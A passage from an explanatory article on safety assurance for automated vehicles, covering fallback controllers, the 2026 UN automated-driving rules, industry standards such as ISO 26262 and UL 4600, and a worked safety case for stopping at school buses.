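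In one simulation, the car was accelerating to merge ahead of another vehicle when a third vehicle braked. This broke an assumption behind the planned manoeuvre, so the collision-avoiding controller took over and braked in the lane. It then handed control back to the other fallback controller, which chose a new manoeuvre and slowed to merge behind the vehicle it had planned to overtake. A fallback that could only stop would have left the car standing in the lane.

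The main planner in this test was a conventional research prototype from Mazda, but the design would work the same way with a neural network. In either case, the car must be able to locate the shoulder and detect whether anyone is on it. If the sensors it uses for this have failed, braking in its lane may be the least dangerous option left.

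## The United Nations rules of 2026: what a manufacturer must show

A car with a learned planner, a monitor and a fallback controller still needs permission to drive on public roads. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. Both require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and to keep monitoring the cars once they are on the road, but neither requires a formal guarantee.

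### Two treaties, two timetables

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. In these three markets, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Treaty members that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has largely the same technical content but belongs to a 1998 treaty, whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates, so each country decides whether and how to turn GTR No. 26 into law.

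Twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the GTR and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. Each member should now start work on adopting all or part of it. A member that finds it can't must tell WP.29 why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 will take longer to enter into force than early reports suggested. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) put its expected entry into force about a month away, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still refers to it as a draft. It will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notice.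 It won't bind members that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet.

Both sets of rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that can ask a person to take over. They don't cover driver assistance. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It won't by itself put driverless cars on the road when it enters into force, because national authorities still have to grant the approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

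### Unreasonable risk and the careful driver

The January 2026 draft of the GTR makes "the absence of unreasonable risk" the general safety standard, according to a letter to NHTSA from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and their suppliers. This standard allows some risk to remain. Under EU law, as the first section explained, that risk is measured against manually driven vehicles.

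The draft also says the system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The human benchmark for Waymo's cars is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If competent and careful drivers had half as many, a car with 2.5 would be safer than average but still fall short of the UN standard.

Nobody has measured the true figure for careful drivers. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define the baseline or specify how a manufacturer would show that its system meets it. A proposal for the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves this to the manufacturer, which should explain how it determines and applies the baseline. The proposal does not presume that any single approach is better, so two companies could use different benchmarks and an authority could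 accept both.

### "Shall not cause collisions"

One requirement in the draft, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", looks like a formal guarantee. The Alliance calls this unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The Alliance is right that no set of tests could establish such a claim. Its point about stopping distances is weaker, since a car can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. As with RSS, a system could also meet the requirement and still be in a collision it did not cause.

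The evidence for this requirement comes largely from tests and investigations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a guidance proposal from the engineering association SAE, under which the manufacturer must find the root cause of any collision involving the system during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's tests. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause. Collisions after approval are handled through the monitoring process.

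A manufacturer could include a proof in its evidence. The invariant from the highway study, for example, could support a claim about following distance, but the manufacturer would also need evidence for the assumed braking rates and sensor errors.

The older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains more fixed numbers. The text reproduced by Lexploria sets the minimum following distance as the car's speed times a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at about 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 m. At that speed, the RSS formula, with the same response time and acceleration as before and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s², gives 17 m if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and 30 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². An inspector can check the 26.7 m by measuring it, without using a theory of safe driving.

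The 2026 rules rely less on such figures. In March, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

### Tests, simulators and updates

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning people to deal with them and checking that they have. It must then test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Draft guidance suggests judging how complete the tests are by environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule, and states that none of these is enough alone. The assessor can run further tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, and can run some of them in simulation.

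Simulated results count only if the manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible. The Alliance complains that the draft covers even the qualifications of individual staff, yet sets no threshold for "sufficient" validation. Staff qualifications are only indirect evidence of a good simulator, but the flaws in the highway study's simulator show that the concern behind the rule is well founded.

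The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so the same main duties apply whether a neural network or hand-written code drives the car. However, the drafters clarified the GTR's statement on the use of artificial intelligence in a working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

Software updates and remote assistance were the two weak points in the Waymo school bus case, and the drafters still have work to do on both. The systems must be able to receive software updates, but in May 2026 the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as future work. It put remote assistance among the topics that the first versions don't address. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by three years. The group is also preparing a guidance document that explains the rules without adding obligations.

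### Monitoring as a legal duty

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars' performance and report serious events to the authorities. US operators already have similar duties to report crashes, and the Alliance wants the two systems merged. It also finds the reporting thresholds too low. One is an injury that needs "medical attention", which might include an injury that sends someone to a pharmacy for a bandage. Another is damage that requires a tow truck, which a minor knock to a sensor could cause.

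Dangerous driving can also meet neither threshold. For example, if a vehicle passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the authority might hear about it only from the school, unless the violation is reportable on other grounds.

Under SAE's proposed guidance, a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared operational design domain shows that it is one. For school buses, frequency means violations per encounter, so a manufacturer making this judgement has to record encounters as well as violations.

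### Four standards behind the paperwork

The UN rules leave much of the engineering method to the manufacturer, and industry standards supply much of it. One of these, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, then follow stricter procedures for the worse ones. They write requirements, divide them among components and test each component against its own. This process fits learned components poorly, because nobody can write the requirement "detect pedestrians" in terms of pixels, and a network that misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Engineers also check that their tests execute every branch of the code, but a network performs much the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph of an empty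 road can execute nearly all of the network's code.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that can't make out a cyclist against a low sun. Engineers reduce the known hazards of this kind and search for unknown ones, along with the conditions that trigger them. Car B's failure with the person lying in the road is in this category. The standard gives engineers a reason to look for such failures, but they can't use it to determine when they have found every case.

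UL 4600 is a 2020 US standard for autonomous vehicles that Phil Koopman helped to write. It requires a safety case, in which the developer must address each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would show when a claim is no longer true. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a road test that every car must pass.

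ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals with the learned component itself. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800's requirements for the quality and coverage of training and test data, monitoring while the system runs, and learning from data collected on the road. For school buses, for example, the developer would need to show that the data include images of buses at night, in rain and with the stop arm partly hidden. The paper adds that developers of end-to-end systems can't rely on standards alone, because validated standards for such new technology are lacking.

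### A safety case for one claim

A safety case links a claim to evidence through an argument. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, use a method called Assurance 2.0. It adds "defeaters", reasons why the claim might be false. The developer must refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

Their argument starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They replace this with the testable claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, which means they must also claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the work into 15 stages, from collecting requirements to maintaining the cars in service, and examine each from six angles: people, tools, methods, materials, measurement and organisation. This gives up to 90 smaller claims. Covering every combination makes it harder to overlook a subject,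 but someone still has to judge whether each claim is true.

Take the claim "the car stops for a stopped school bus". It needs a more precise form: wherever the law requires it, the car stops for a bus that is showing its red lights or stop arm and stays stopped until the signals end. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches the law | Legal review for every state in which the car drives | Laws differ on divided roads, and legislators change them |
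| The car detects active signals in time | Recorded encounters, staged tests with real buses | Another vehicle may hide the lights and the stop arm |
| After detecting them, the car stays stopped | Proof of the priority rule, simulation | Another function may still order the car to move |
| Remote staff don't wrongly release the car | Trials with recorded scenes, review of past answers | Staff may see an unclear image or answer in a hurry |
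| New software preserves all of this | The same tests before each release | A change may create a situation that the tests lack |
| The company finds violations on the road | Vehicle logs, cameras on school buses | A car that misses the signals may log no violation |

Engineers can quantify some of these claims. Suppose the company wants at most one violation per 10,000 encounters. Let p₁ be the probability of missing the signals, p₂ of moving off after detecting them, and p₃ of a wrongful release by remote staff. The total violation rate from these causes is at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃, whether or not the failures are independent. If the limits on these probabilities are 1/20,000, 1/50,000 and 1/50,000, they add up to 0.9 violations per 10,000 encounters, which meets the target.

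By the 3/n rule, the company needs 60,000 independent encounters without a failure to show the first limit at 95% confidence, and 150,000 for each of the others. Each limit would still have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold may be only 85%. To reach 95% for all three together, the company needs about 98.3% for each, which raises the numbers to roughly 82,000 and 205,000 encounters.

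A proof could replace the tests for p₂, if the company also shows that the software in the car matches the model in the proof. No proof is available for remote workers, and nobody will test them with 205,000 bus scenes, so the company would do better to change the design, for example by keeping the car stopped unless two workers agree that it may go. The remaining defeater would be that both workers see the same unclear picture and make the same mistake.

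This method might have prevented Waymo's fault. A reviewer who asked which other functions can make a stopped car move might have found the one that clears the way for priority vehicles. But the method depends on somebody thinking to ask that question, which is easier in hindsight.

### Who checks the argument

No single kind of evidence is enough for a learned driving system, which is the best reason to use a safety case. A safety case can combine miles driven, proofs and simulation, using each where it is strongest. It can also avoid a weakness of fixed tests, where developers who know the scenes in advance can train the network on them.

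But the company that wants to sell the car also writes the argument that it is safe. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the handling of remaining doubts among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If the company runs 14 test campaigns of this length, making small changes between them that don't help, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will have no failures. A company that sincerely believes its last change worked could present that campaign as evidence.

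Defeaters help only if someone has a reason to pursue them, and an employee facing a launch date may not. An assessor can do more by asking to see every campaign, including the abandoned ones, and by choosing new scenarios for the authority's own tests. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity for this and argues that reviewing a company's processes doesn't set a minimum level of safety. It represents companies that would have to do the paperwork, but it is right about the minimum, because without a fixed threshold two competent assessors can read the same safety case and disagree.

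Under the 1958 treaty, such a disagreement affects more than one country. When Switzerland asked whose authorities must be competent to assess these systems, the United Kingdom's representative answered that the requirement applies only to authorities that grant an approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Other countries may then receive a car whose safety case their own authorities would have rejected.

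Regulators can reduce this problem by adding fixed minimum tests to the safety case. An EU regulation already combines performance requirements and tests with documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". China's delegate told the drafters that her country's rules would build on the GTR with more detailed provisions. Before reading the manufacturer's argument, an authority could require the car to stay stopped for a school bus in a set of staged encounters. Such a test would be too small to show that failures are rare, so the manufacturer would still need the rest of the safety case.
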